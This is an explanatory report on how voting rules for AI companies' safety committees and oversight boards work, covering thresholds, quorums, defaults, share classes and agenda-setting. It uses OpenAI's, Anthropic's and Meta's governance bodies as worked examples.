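# Voting rules for AI company safety committees and oversight boards: weights, thresholds, quorums and audits

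## The parts of a voting rule

A safety committee or oversight board at an AI company decides, or advises on, whether the company trains, releases or holds back an AI system. Its voting rule (also called an aggregation rule) is the procedure that turns its members' votes into one decision. The same opinions can lead to different decisions under different rules. For example, if four members split evenly over a model, they may release it or hold it back, depending on the rule for ties already set in the charter.

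In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) set out the choices a company faces when it writes a voting rule. They define an ethics board as any collective body meant to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour, and they expect virtually all such boards to decide by voting.

### Who is voting, and on what

Only some of these bodies can stop a release, so the effect of a vote to hold a model back depends on which body takes it.

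A board committee is a small group of directors who do part of the full board's work. If the board has given the committee the power to stop a release, management has to comply. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee began in 2024 as an advisory body. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman*, its replacement a few months later could delay a release until the company had dealt with the safety concerns.

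An internal advisory group consists of employees whose vote produces a recommendation that an executive can ignore. Microsoft's AETHER Committee, which advises the company's leadership on AI, is an example. Schuett and colleagues think that internal groups get information more easily than outsiders do, but note that management can disband them and nobody can enforce their decisions. A company may have several bodies at once. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni protested their dismissal from OpenAI in a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to three of the company's bodies: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council.

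An outside oversight board is legally separate from the company and deals with it under a contract. As of 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board that could make binding decisions, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what may stay up on Facebook and Instagram. A company that ignores such a board's binding decision is at worst liable for breach of contract. The contract may also let the company's directors override the board if they reach the same majority that the board reached, in which case anyone judging the board's voting rule has to read the directors' rule too.

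The last kind of body elects the people who vote on releases, or the people who appoint them, but does not vote on releases itself. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a trust of five members with no financial stake in the company, who select and remove some of its directors. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the trust's appointees had become a majority of the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can only change the directors and cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. The trust also advises the company's leadership on major decisions about AI risk, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. A trust need not use the same voting rule for electing directors and for giving advice.

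### Counting the votes

A hypothetical committee has five members, A to E, with weights of 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1. They have nine votes in all, and a proposal to release a model needs six to pass.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight | The number of votes a member's ballot counts for | A's ballot counts for 3 |
| Threshold | The total of votes a proposal needs to pass | 6 votes |
| Base | What the threshold is a share of: all members, members present, or votes cast | Two-thirds of all nine votes, whoever turns up |
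| Quorum | The number of members who must be present for a vote to be valid | Three of the five |
| Default outcome | What happens if no proposal passes | The company does not release the model |
| Blocking minority | A group large enough to stop a proposal from passing | A and D, whose 4 votes leave only 5 for everyone else |
| Veto | The ability of one member or group to stop any proposal alone | No single member has one at a threshold of 6; A has one at 7 |

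Write $w_i$ for the weight of member $i$, $Y$ for the set of members in favour, and $q$ for the threshold, which the literature on voting power calls the quota. Given a quorum, the proposal passes if

$$\sum_{i \in Y} w_i \ge q.$$

If everybody has one vote, this is just a head count.

By the same inequality, a group can block a proposal whenever its weight is greater than $W - q$, where $W$ is the sum of all the weights. In the example $W - q$ is 3, so blocking takes 4 votes, and no single member has that many. If the threshold rises from 6 to 7, $W - q$ falls to 2, and A can block alone with three votes. A drafter who raised the threshold only to make releases harder might well not notice that this also gave A a veto.

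This assumes that $q$ is a fixed number, which is true only if the base is all members. Suppose a committee has ten members with one vote each and requires more than half. Seven attend; three vote for the proposal, two vote against, and two abstain. The proposal needs six votes if the base is all members, four if it is members present, and three if it is votes cast, so it passes only on the last base. If the charter requires "a majority" without naming the base, it is unclear whether the proposal passed.

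### The choices on Schuett and colleagues' list

Schuett and colleagues list the type of majority first. A board can require an absolute majority, which they define as more than half of the votes; a qualified majority, such as 67% or unanimity; or only a plurality, where the option with the most votes wins even if it has less than half. Plurality makes a difference only when there are at least three options, such as release, release with restrictions, and hold. They also distinguish a majority of all members from a majority of those present, which Meta's Oversight Board uses. Other writers use "absolute majority" only for a majority of all members, so it is safer to write out the required share and what it is a share of.

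A voting rule also sets who may vote. A charter can give every member a vote on everything, leave certain questions to a subcommittee, or have specialists who advise without voting. The board may also lend a vote to a non-member, such as an outside expert on one issue. This is a significant step, because whoever chooses the expert is in effect choosing a vote, possibly after learning how the regular members lean.

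Under "voting power" they ask how much each vote should count. This report calls that weight, and uses "voting power" to mean how often a member's vote can change the result, which a later section measures. They expect the question to be irrelevant for most boards because "one person, one vote" is so commonsensical. The only alternative they describe is quadratic voting, which lets members express how strongly they feel as well as which side they are on. Each member has a budget of credits, and the number of credits used is the square of the number of votes cast, so one vote uses one credit, two use four, and three use nine.

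A quorum can be anything from one member to all of them, unless the law requires otherwise. Schuett and colleagues call it natural to set the quorum at the number of members who could form a majority. A board may have different quorums for different decisions. A decision made without a quorum may be void or open to challenge.

The remaining choices that affect the count are whether members may abstain and whether they may vote by proxy. Members may want to abstain because they feel badly informed, are unsure, or mildly disapprove but do not want to block the decision. A board can allow abstention always, never, or only for some decisions, but a member with a conflict of interest has to abstain. A proxy votes on an absent member's behalf, and a board might accept proxies only in case of illness, or only for less important matters. Meta's Oversight Board bars proxies altogether, and bars abstention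 only when it deliberates on a case.

A voting rule also covers seemingly clerical matters, such as who can call a meeting, how much notice members get, and who keeps the minutes. Of these, the power to call a meeting matters most. If a board can hold a special meeting only when the company asks for one, the company decides whether there is a vote at all, and even a low threshold doesn't help the members.

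### How votes become unequal without written weights

Boards will probably keep giving each member one vote. But a company can still make members' influence very unequal without writing weighted votes into its charter.

Share classes are the simplest case. In Anthropic's structure, ordinary Class A shares carry one vote each, and a single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the company's final prospectus, explains that the Class F share gains votes when the company issues more Class A shares, so that it keeps its proportion. A company owned by the seven founders holds the share, and each founder has one vote on how to use it. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* observes that any four of them can therefore direct the whole 50.1%.

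Casting the founders' 50.1% of the votes as a bloc matters more than the percentage itself. Suppose the founders split 4–3 on a question that needs a simple majority of all votes. If each founder cast a seventh of the 50.1% separately, the four would have about 28.6% and the three about 21.5%, and the three would win if they had a little over 57% of the Class A votes. Because the 50.1% is cast as a unit, the three lose even with every Class A vote behind them. Four founders can therefore outvote everyone else, even though each founder has an equal vote inside the bloc and each ordinary share has an equal vote outside it. Founders may also own Class A shares, which they can vote as they like.

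Different classes of shares may also vote on different questions, so a holder's weight can change from one question to another. The trust's Class T share elects its own directors and generally has no vote on other shareholder matters, while Class E gives employees a vote on limited matters only. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Because the trust chooses most of the board, a drafter would want to check who can change the terms on which it does so.

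An appointer who fills several seats has a similar effect. If one appointer chooses five members of a nine-member board with one vote each, and those five always agree, the other four are null members, meaning that their votes can never change the result. The five may not always agree, since directors have legal duties of their own and may vote in ways the appointer didn't expect. How free they feel to do so depends a good deal on whether the appointer can also remove them. This is why Schuett and colleagues want removal to require a special majority and a special reason, and never to follow from a member's substantive decisions.

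When people sit on two bodies, fewer people may be needed to approve a decision. Suppose a release needs three votes out of five in an advisory group and two out of three on a board committee. With no overlap, at least five people out of eight must agree. If two people sit on both, there are only six people, and three are enough, because the two shared members can carry the committee by themselves and need only one more adviser. This effect isn't visible from either body's rule alone. Overlaps of some kind are common. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is one of the seven founders who direct the Class F share, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that she also sits on the board's nominating committee. At OpenAI, chief executive Sam Altman sat on the first safety committee, but the company left him off its replacement.

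Separate chambers can give members unequal power even when each member has one vote. A chamber is a group of members, usually one kind of stakeholder, whose votes the body counts separately. If two company engineers form one chamber and eight outside experts form another, and a proposal needs more than half of each, one engineer can block it, since one out of two is not more than half. Blocking it in the other chamber takes four experts. A proposal can therefore fail even if nine of the ten members support it.

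### What happens when nothing passes

Suppose a committee of four needs three votes to act, and its members split 2–2 over whether to release a model. If the rule is "release unless the committee objects", a motion to object gets two votes and fails, so the company releases the model. If the rule is instead "hold unless the committee approves" and the members' views are unchanged, a motion to approve also gets two votes and fails, so the company holds the model back.

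| Members for and against release | Release unless the committee objects | Hold unless the committee approves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4–0 | Release | Release |
| 3–1 | Release | Release |
| 2–2 | Release | Hold |
| 1–3 | Hold | Hold |
| 0–4 | Hold | Hold |

For a small committee under majority rule, the default decides only one row out of five, but its share grows with the threshold. If $n$ members all vote, with one vote each and a threshold $q$ of more than half, the default decides $2q - n - 1$ of the possible splits, because neither side reaches the threshold. A committee of nine that acts by simple majority ($q = 5$) has no such splits. At two-thirds ($q = 6$) it has two, 5–4 and 4–5, and the default can defeat a majority. Under "release unless the committee objects", the company releases the model even if five of the nine members want to hold it. At unanimity ($q = 9$) there are eight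 such splits, all except 9–0 and 0–9.

Schuett and colleagues warn that too high a majority or quorum could bias a board towards inaction. That is true of the board, but the effect on the company depends on the default. Where releases go ahead unless somebody objects, a high threshold intended as a precaution makes releases harder to stop. This is the case when a board has only the power to delay. If its members cannot muster the votes to use that power, the release goes ahead as planned unless some other rule requires their approval.

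Very small bodies depend most on the default. The safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board had two members when the company filed to go public, according to KSL. If a committee of two decides by majority, it needs both votes, so the default applies whenever the members disagree. Larger bodies can also tie, even when every member votes. Meta's Oversight Board, with 22 members in 2023, and AETHER, with 20, could both have done so.

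A rule's default can pass the question to someone else instead of being "release" or "hold". According to Libnanews, if Anthropic's founders reach no majority on how to vote their Class F share, the share generally follows the split among the Class A votes, subject to a quorum. The ordinary shareholders, who can change nothing while four founders agree, would then decide the outcome.

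## The voting rules AI companies have in force

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have published the full voting rule of its safety committee, so an outsider must piece it together from several legal documents. The certificate of incorporation, which a company files with the state, creates the classes of shares and determines who elects which directors. The bylaws usually set the quorum, the voting threshold and the notice that members must get before a meeting. Board resolutions create each committee and define its powers, but companies rarely publish them. Sometimes the only public trace of a resolution is a reference in a regulator's agreement or a share-offering document.

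When reconstructing a voting rule, it helps to date every clause, because companies amend these documents often and an old version can circulate for years. It also helps to check whether a committee has its own rule, since many use the board's.

### The vote to remove OpenAI's chief executive

On 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controls OpenAI removed Sam Altman as chief executive. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* lists the six directors at the time: the co-founders Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and the independent members Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Four of the six, Sutskever and the three independents, had lost confidence in Altman.

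OpenAI's bylaws of January 2016, if they still applied, explain why four votes were enough. OpenAI attached them to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) as a charity in California. Each director has one vote, a majority of the directors in office is a quorum, and the board acts by a majority of the directors present. The quorum for a board of six is four. With all six present, removal needed four votes, so the motion would have failed 3–3 if Sutskever had sided with his co-founders Altman and Brockman. Altman and Brockman could not have stopped it by staying away, because the other four directors made a quorum.

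Fortune (2023) reported that Brockman, who chaired the board, did not know the meeting would take place. This seems inconsistent with the 2016 bylaws, which let any two directors call a special meeting but require that every director get at least 48 hours' notice by telephone or electronic message, or four days' notice by post.

The bylaws contain a way around the notice requirement, outside the clauses on board meetings. They make the directors "members" of the corporation, and members can remove a director without a meeting or prior notice if as many sign as would be needed to win a vote with every member present. Four of the six could therefore have removed Altman and Brockman from the board in writing. The board can also act without a meeting if every director agrees in writing, so the remaining four could then have dismissed Altman as chief executive. Whether the directors did this is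 unknown. The manoeuvre might not have survived a challenge, because the certificate of incorporation attached to the same form provides that the corporation has no members.

OpenAI's removal of Altman lasted four days. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts how an employee revolt and pressure from investors brought him back, after which most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The investors had no vote in these decisions. An independent review later attributed the removal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety, so the episode is weak evidence about how OpenAI's directors would vote on a dangerous model. It is better evidence that a valid majority may be unable to keep its decision in force.

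### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

When OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee became an oversight committee of the board, *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024) named four members: Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair; D'Angelo; the retired general Paul Nakasone; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The committee still had four members in November 2025, according to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025). In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, as the non-profit is now called, announced that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, would join. The committee has five members if nobody has left since November 2025.

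It is less clear what these members can do by themselves. In 2024 OpenAI described the committee as overseeing launches, and using its power to delay them, "along with the full board". That wording might have meant that four committee members needed the other directors' agreement. OpenAI made a firmer commitment a year later, when it wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against profit. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that the committee can require mitigation measures, including halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) reports the same commitment.

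The California memorandum also provides for a contract between the non-profit and the company, giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. A right to approve differs from a power to halt when the committee's vote is tied, because a model that needs approval is then held back, while a model the committee can only halt is released.

OpenAI's internal procedure looks more like the latter. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. Stokel-Walker reports that the chief executive or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The contract could still require the committee's approval after that decision. OpenAI promised to give the contract to the attorney general, but the memorandum doesn't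 reproduce it. A fifth member makes ties less likely, but they can still happen when one member is absent.

None of these documents gives the committee's quorum or voting threshold. The memorandum traces the committee's authority to a written consent that the non-profit's board adopted on 15 September 2024, but quotes only one passage from it. The 2016 bylaws would supply both rules, since they apply the board's voting rules to its committees with the necessary changes. A committee of four or five would then need three members for a quorum, and two of those three could halt a release or, if releases require the committee's approval, approve one.

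But OpenAI has probably amended at least part of those bylaws, which cap the board at seven directors. The committee's four original members, plus Christiano and the board's chair, Bret Taylor, make six. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, reports that OpenAI named David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY to its boards in July 2026. If all of these people sit on the Foundation's board, it has at least eight members. The voting clauses may or may not have changed too.

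The 2016 bylaws let a majority of the directors in office choose how committee members are appointed and removed. If that provision still applies, a board majority that disliked how the committee was going to vote could replace some of its members without changing the voting rule. The California Attorney General's terms require OpenAI to give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but replacing a member isn't obviously such a change. The chair has slightly more protection, because OpenAI agreed that the chair will sit on the Foundation's board and not on the company's.

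Kolter told O'Brien that the committee can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot check a reconstruction of the committee's voting rule against actual votes.

### The OpenAI Foundation's control, and the two-thirds claim

The Foundation owns 26% of the company's equity, but its Class N shares give it sole power to appoint the company's directors and power to remove them. (Anthropic's Class N shares, by contrast, generally carry no votes.) The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its material assets, or create most kinds of new shares that could vote on directors. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or gives up its sole right to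 appoint directors.

The agreements with both attorneys general also require the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders, when they vote on safety and security issues. This duty is stricter than the normal one in a public benefit corporation, where directors balance these interests. It would be hard to enforce against an individual vote, though, because a director who wants to release a model for commercial reasons can usually justify the release by the mission too.

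Many directors sit on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that for them "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The regulators asked for only limited separation. The Delaware Department of Justice required at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, to be off the company's board within a year. Kolter and Christiano meet this condition, since Christiano attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer. California's version covers the chair and "at least one current NFP [non-profit] director". On a strict reading, that means someone who was already a director in October 2025, which Christiano was not.

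Kolter and Christiano, the safety committee members without a seat on the company's board, may be in the minority. The other three members sat on OpenAI's board in November 2025. If those three are still on the committee and sit on both boards, they can outvote Kolter and Christiano 3–2.

The rule for removing OpenAI's chief executive also seems to have changed. According to *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), a report in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, bylaws adopted in October 2025 require two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors to agree. Previously, a simple majority of the non-profit's board was enough. The newsletter traces this to an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor, in court documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Musk's lawyers had hired Schizer as an expert witness, according to the Californian news site Piedmont Exedra, so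 the claim comes from one side of the lawsuit. The bylaw itself would be a safer source, though the other side could easily have refuted the claim if it misstated the bylaw's wording.

The number of votes needed for a two-thirds majority depends on how many non-employee directors there are, which is uncertain. There are at least six if Taylor, D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman, Vélez and Vince all still serve on the company's board. With $n$ non-employee directors, removal takes $\lceil 2n/3 \rceil$ votes (two-thirds of $n$, rounded up), and $n - \lceil 2n/3 \rceil + 1$ directors can block it.

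| Non-employee directors | Votes for a simple majority | Votes for two-thirds | Blocking minority at two-thirds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 9 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 7 | 4 |

With six directors, the stricter rule changes nothing, because a simple majority already takes four votes. With eight directors, the stricter rule requires six votes, and three directors can still block removal. A company that goes from six non-employee directors to eight therefore makes its chief executive harder to remove, even if it doesn't amend its bylaws. These figures assume that the threshold is a share of all non-employee directors, in which case an absent director in effect votes to keep the chief executive.

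The Foundation may be able to get around a blocking minority on the company's board. Its own board can remove the company's directors and appoint others, who could then vote the chief executive out. If the Foundation's board still acts by simple majority, a bare majority there could bring about his removal this way, even though five of the company's eight directors could not remove him directly. However, many of the same people sit on both boards, so some directors would have to vote to remove themselves or close colleagues. They would also know that most of the last directors to dismiss Altman lost their seats.

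### How Anthropic's trust elects directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes four of the company's seven directors, and the founders control the election of the other three through their Class F share. Anthropic set out these terms in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October for the public offering it completed in November. The trust acquired its seats gradually. In 2023 Anthropic tied the number of seats to time and to the money the company had raised, and promised the trust a majority within four years.

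Anthropic's trust could elect four of the company's seven directors, but a vacancy left it without a majority of the votes. In early October 2026, before the offering, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, listed who held each seat. Common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, holders of voting preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi, and the trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The trust's fourth seat was vacant, so its directors were three of six. The certificate of incorporation let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie, so his side would have won a 3–3 split between the trust's directors and the rest.

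When all six directors vote, this tie-break has the same effect as giving the chief executive two of seven votes and requiring four to win. He wins with any two colleagues, and four of the other five must vote together to beat him. If the trust fills its vacant seat, its four directors can win 4–3, and the tie-break no longer matters as long as all seven vote. loops expected Anthropic to amend the certificate again just before the offering, so the tie-break may not apply to the public company.

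An earlier certificate also required certain matters, listed in a private agreement, to be approved by either 61% of the directors or the one director whom the preferred shareholders elected. With three of five directors (60%) or four of seven (about 57%), the trust's directors would have fallen one vote short, whereas the preferred shareholders' director could approve a matter alone. The provision was no longer in the certificate by October 2026, although loops thinks that a non-public agreement with investors probably still gave that director some powers.

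Less is known about how the trust itself decides. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors. If a simple majority is enough, three of the five could drop the other two within a year by not re-electing them. The trust agreement sets the required majority, but it was not public when loops wrote. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that there were four trustees in late October 2026: Neil "Buddy" Shah, Richard Fontaine, Ben Bernanke and Christopher Stubbs. Four trustees can split 2–2 over a director, and it isn't publicly known whether the seat then stays empty.

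The trust's influence over individual releases is indirect. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit mandate for Anthropic to defer to the board on releases. Both members of the board's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and Liddell, hold seats that the trust fills. No voting threshold for the committee is public, and it is unclear whether management needs its approval before releasing a model.

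The balance between the founders and everyone else will also shift over time. Any four of the seven founders can now direct the Class F share. Lichtenberg reports that the share lapses only after the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days. If only three remained and still decided by majority, two people could direct it.

KSL reports that once the Class F share is gone, Anthropic will divide its board into three groups of similar size with three-year terms. On a board of seven, a new majority of shareholders could then replace at most three directors at each annual election, so it would need at least two elections to take control, even if the trust no longer chose any directors.

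### Whether stockholders can override the trust

Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that stockholders could take away the trust's power to elect directors, which weakens that power. Most changes to the trust would need the agreement of the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. But "failsafe" provisions would let sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders make changes without the trustees' consent. The required supermajorities would rise as the trust gained power.

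Anthropic argued for this because the trust was an experiment, and such experiments are rarely right on the first try. If nobody could amend the trust, a design error would be permanent. The threshold for amending it was to rise over time because the company expected to need fewer corrections as it gained experience, while the stakes would increase. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the trust's legal designers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, presented the provision as a safeguard for stockholders against the trustees' actions. This worry is reasonable, since five people who choose their own successors and have no financial stake could also make bad decisions, and somebody has to be able to correct them.

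*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues from the same provision that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked, because it had published neither the size of the supermajorities needed for an override nor the trust agreement. If a few large investors could assemble the votes, the trustees would know it and might never elect a director those investors opposed, so the override would work without being used. The paper also points to a clause that lets the company, and groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough, enforce the trust.

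The enforcement clause is probably the weaker part of this case. The trust is a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim and has no individual beneficiaries who could sue the trustees for neglecting that aim, so someone else needs the right to sue. A right to make trustees follow the trust's terms also differs from a right to change those terms, although how much depends on the terms.

The supermajorities matter more, and some later became public. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the thresholds for changing the trust's provisions from the version of the certificate then on file in Delaware. Longterm Wiki, an automated reference site whose summaries need checking against the originals, describes an earlier and a later stage.

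| Document and stage | Stockholder votes needed | Other conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's 2023 announcement | "Sufficiently large supermajorities", without figures | None stated |
| Earlier certificate, initial stage | 75% of the voting power, as one of two alternative routes | 75% of the board |
| Earlier certificate, later stage | Either 85% of the general voting power, leaving out the trust's shares; or 75% of the founders' voting common stock, 50% of the Series A preferred stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of the board |
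| Certificate in force in early October 2026 | No route without the trust's consent | The unpublished trust agreement may contain one |

The start date of the later stage is uncertain. One entry in the Longterm Wiki gives November 2024, and another, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, gives November 2025. This leaves it unclear which threshold applied between those dates, but doesn't affect the current rules, because Anthropic has since replaced that certificate.

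In the later stage, holders of just over 15% of the votes could block the 85% route. The alternative route gave the founders a large say. In September 2026 each founder held between 241 and 246 million Class A shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If their holdings were also nearly equal under the earlier certificate, five of the seven founders held about 71% of the founders' stock, which was too little for that route, so any two founders could block it.

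An amendment to the certificate also needed the votes of 75% of the board. On a board of seven that means six votes, so any two directors could block an amendment. Once the trust had two loyal directors, it was safe from a hostile change to the certificate, even without a board majority. This protection covered only the certificate, not changes that stockholders could make through the trust agreement.

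The certificate that loops examined in October 2026 had no provision for other shareholders to override the trust, so whether they can do so depends almost entirely on the trust agreement. The certificate did allow the trust's Class T shares to be converted into ordinary ones, but only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of stock. loops infers that any mechanism for dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement, and presumes from Anthropic's 2023 announcement that a large majority of shareholders could use it. Nobody can confirm this from the certificate.

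The public offering changed who could reach a supermajority. If the founders' Class F share can vote its 50.1% on changes to the trust, any stockholder override that requires more than half of all votes needs the support of the founders' company. If the old 85% requirement had carried over on those terms, the founders would have needed about 70% of the Class A votes as well as their own. Lichtenberg adds that Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which have no vote unless the law requires one. The critics' original fear, that big commercial investors might unite against the trust, is therefore less plausible than in 2023.

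The founders' power now deserves the most attention. thezvi also reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees joined them. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure needs substantial agreement from a variety of parties, which suggests that the founders can't do it alone. Drafters shouldn't apply the older percentages to the public company. Anthropic refers readers to the filing's sections on governance and capital stock for the details, and a drafter who wants to copy the arrangement should start there and then ask for the trust agreement.

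The critics were right that the published documents didn't show the trust was independent, but the documents don't show that it is powerless either. The trustees would have a great deal of freedom if an override needed 85% of the votes, and much less if it needed only the founders and a friendly group of employees.

### Meta's Oversight Board and the other companies

Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content, not AI releases, is more open about its procedure. Its decisions have included a note that panels of five members prepare them and a majority of the board approves them. Schuett and colleagues take this to mean a majority of those present. Three panel members can therefore settle a draft, but it needs wider support to become the board's decision.

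The approval vote matters because a panel of five can easily differ from the full board. Suppose nine of 22 members hold a certain view and five members are drawn at random. The minority will have at least three of the five seats in about 32% of draws. If the panel's decision were final, chance would settle many close cases. A vote of the full board lets the majority reject the draft, if enough of its members take part and are willing to overrule colleagues who have studied the case more closely.

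It is unclear whether Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI or Meta's AI division publishes a voting rule for an internal safety body. Such a rule may be in a safety framework, a committee charter or an exhibit to a securities filing, under a title that doesn't mention voting. A company may also have a committee that never formally votes, because it advises one executive who makes the decision.

No AI company's safety committee is known to use written voting weights. OpenAI's 2016 bylaws give each director one vote, both on the board and on its committees. Anthropic has not published a voting rule for its two-member committee. Anthropic's Class F share carries a written weight, but only in shareholder votes. The closest thing to a written weight on a board is the tie-break that Anthropic's chief executive had before the offering.

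## Choosing how the question is put

Even when every member has one vote, whoever drafts the question can change the result. The drafter decides how many options go to a vote, whether members judge the criteria for a release or the release itself, and whether they vote together or in panels.

### Two options or three

Suppose nine members must choose between releasing a model, releasing it with restrictions, and holding it back. They rank the options as follows.

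| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Release | Restricted release | Hold |
| 3 | Hold | Restricted release | Release |
| 2 | Restricted release | Hold | Release |

Under plurality, each member votes for one option, and release wins with four votes, against three for hold and two for restricted release. In a run-off between the top two, restricted release drops out, its two supporters switch to hold, and hold beats release 5–4. If the committee compares the options in pairs, restricted release wins, beating release 5–4 and hold 6–3. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, gives an example with the same pattern, with 100 voters choosing among three British parties.

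Plurality does worst here because it selects release, which five of the nine members rank last. It counts only first choices, so it can select an option that most members like least. A run-off can't do that, because such an option would lose the final to any opponent. But a run-off can eliminate a good compromise early. Here it drops restricted release, which no member ranks last, because only two members rank it first. Theorists call an option that beats every other in pairwise votes a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French philosopher who proposed comparing options this way.

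The committee could avoid all this by voting on only two options. Majority rule is then unusually well justified. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that treats members alike, treats options alike, never counts a vote against the option it supports, and lets a single changed vote break any tie. Members also have no reason to vote against their real preferences. Miller notes that no rule without an element of chance can guarantee this when there are three or more options.

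When a committee votes between two options, whoever chooses the options can change the result. These nine members vote 5–4 to hold the model back if the question is "release or hold?", but 6–3 to release it with restrictions if the question is "restricted release or hold?" A company that lets its management write the question lets management choose between those results.

Adding an option can matter as much as leaving one out. In a two-way vote, hold would beat release 5–4. Under plurality, adding restricted release takes two votes from hold, so release beats hold 4–3 and wins. A member who wants a full release could therefore gain by proposing a compromise they expect to fail. They could also list a three-month hold and a six-month hold separately to split the cautious members' votes.

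Scoring rules have the opposite weakness, because a minority can win by adding a worse version of its own proposal. Under the Borda rule, a member's last choice gets no points, the next one point, and so on up the ranking. Restricted release would win here with 11 points, against 8 each for the other two. But suppose ten members are choosing between release and hold, and six prefer hold. The other four propose a third option, releasing a week later, which everybody considers slightly worse than releasing now. If the six rank it last and the four rank it second, release beats hold by 14 points to 12. Miller demonstrates the same trick with political parties.

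Approval voting lets members vote for as many options as they like. It doesn't penalise similar options, but the result depends on how many options each member approves. If the nine members approve only their first choices, release wins. If they all approve their top two, restricted release wins with nine votes. If only the two supporters of restricted release add a second choice, hold wins with five.

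A run-off has a stranger defect, which is that an option can lose because it gained support. Take a board of 17:

| Members | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 6 | Restricted release, release, hold |
| 2 | Release, restricted release, hold |
| 4 | Release, hold, restricted release |
| 5 | Hold, restricted release, release |

Hold drops out first, and restricted release then beats release 11–6. Suppose the two members in the second row become more cautious and move restricted release to the top. Release then has only four first choices, so it drops out instead of hold. Its four remaining supporters prefer hold to restricted release, so hold wins the final 9–8.

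Members can also exploit a run-off. On the nine-member committee, two of the four who favour release could vote for restricted release in the first round. Restricted release would then reach the final against hold and win 6–3. All four would prefer that result to hold, which wins if they vote honestly.

Pairwise comparison seems the best of these rules for a choice between release, restricted release and hold. There are only three pairs, so a committee can vote on all of them in a few minutes. The main objection is that a Condorcet winner may have few enthusiasts (two out of nine here), and a compromise may be popular only because nobody has looked closely at whether the restrictions would work. The rule also needs a fallback, because sometimes no option beats all the others.

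### Who controls the order of votes

Committees often don't vote on every pair of options. One member moves a proposal, another moves an amendment, and the winner of one vote goes into the next. If there is a Condorcet winner and members vote honestly, the order doesn't matter, because the Condorcet winner beats every other option one-on-one. The chair of the nine-member committee could put the pairs in any order and restricted release would still win.

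The order of the votes decides the outcome when majority preferences run in a circle. Suppose the nine members split into three equal groups. The first ranks release first, then restricted release, then hold. The second ranks restricted release first, then hold, then release. The third ranks hold first, then release, then restricted release, perhaps because its members think the restrictions would give false reassurance. Release beats restricted release, restricted release beats hold, and hold beats release, each by 6–3, so whichever option the chair keeps for the final vote wins.

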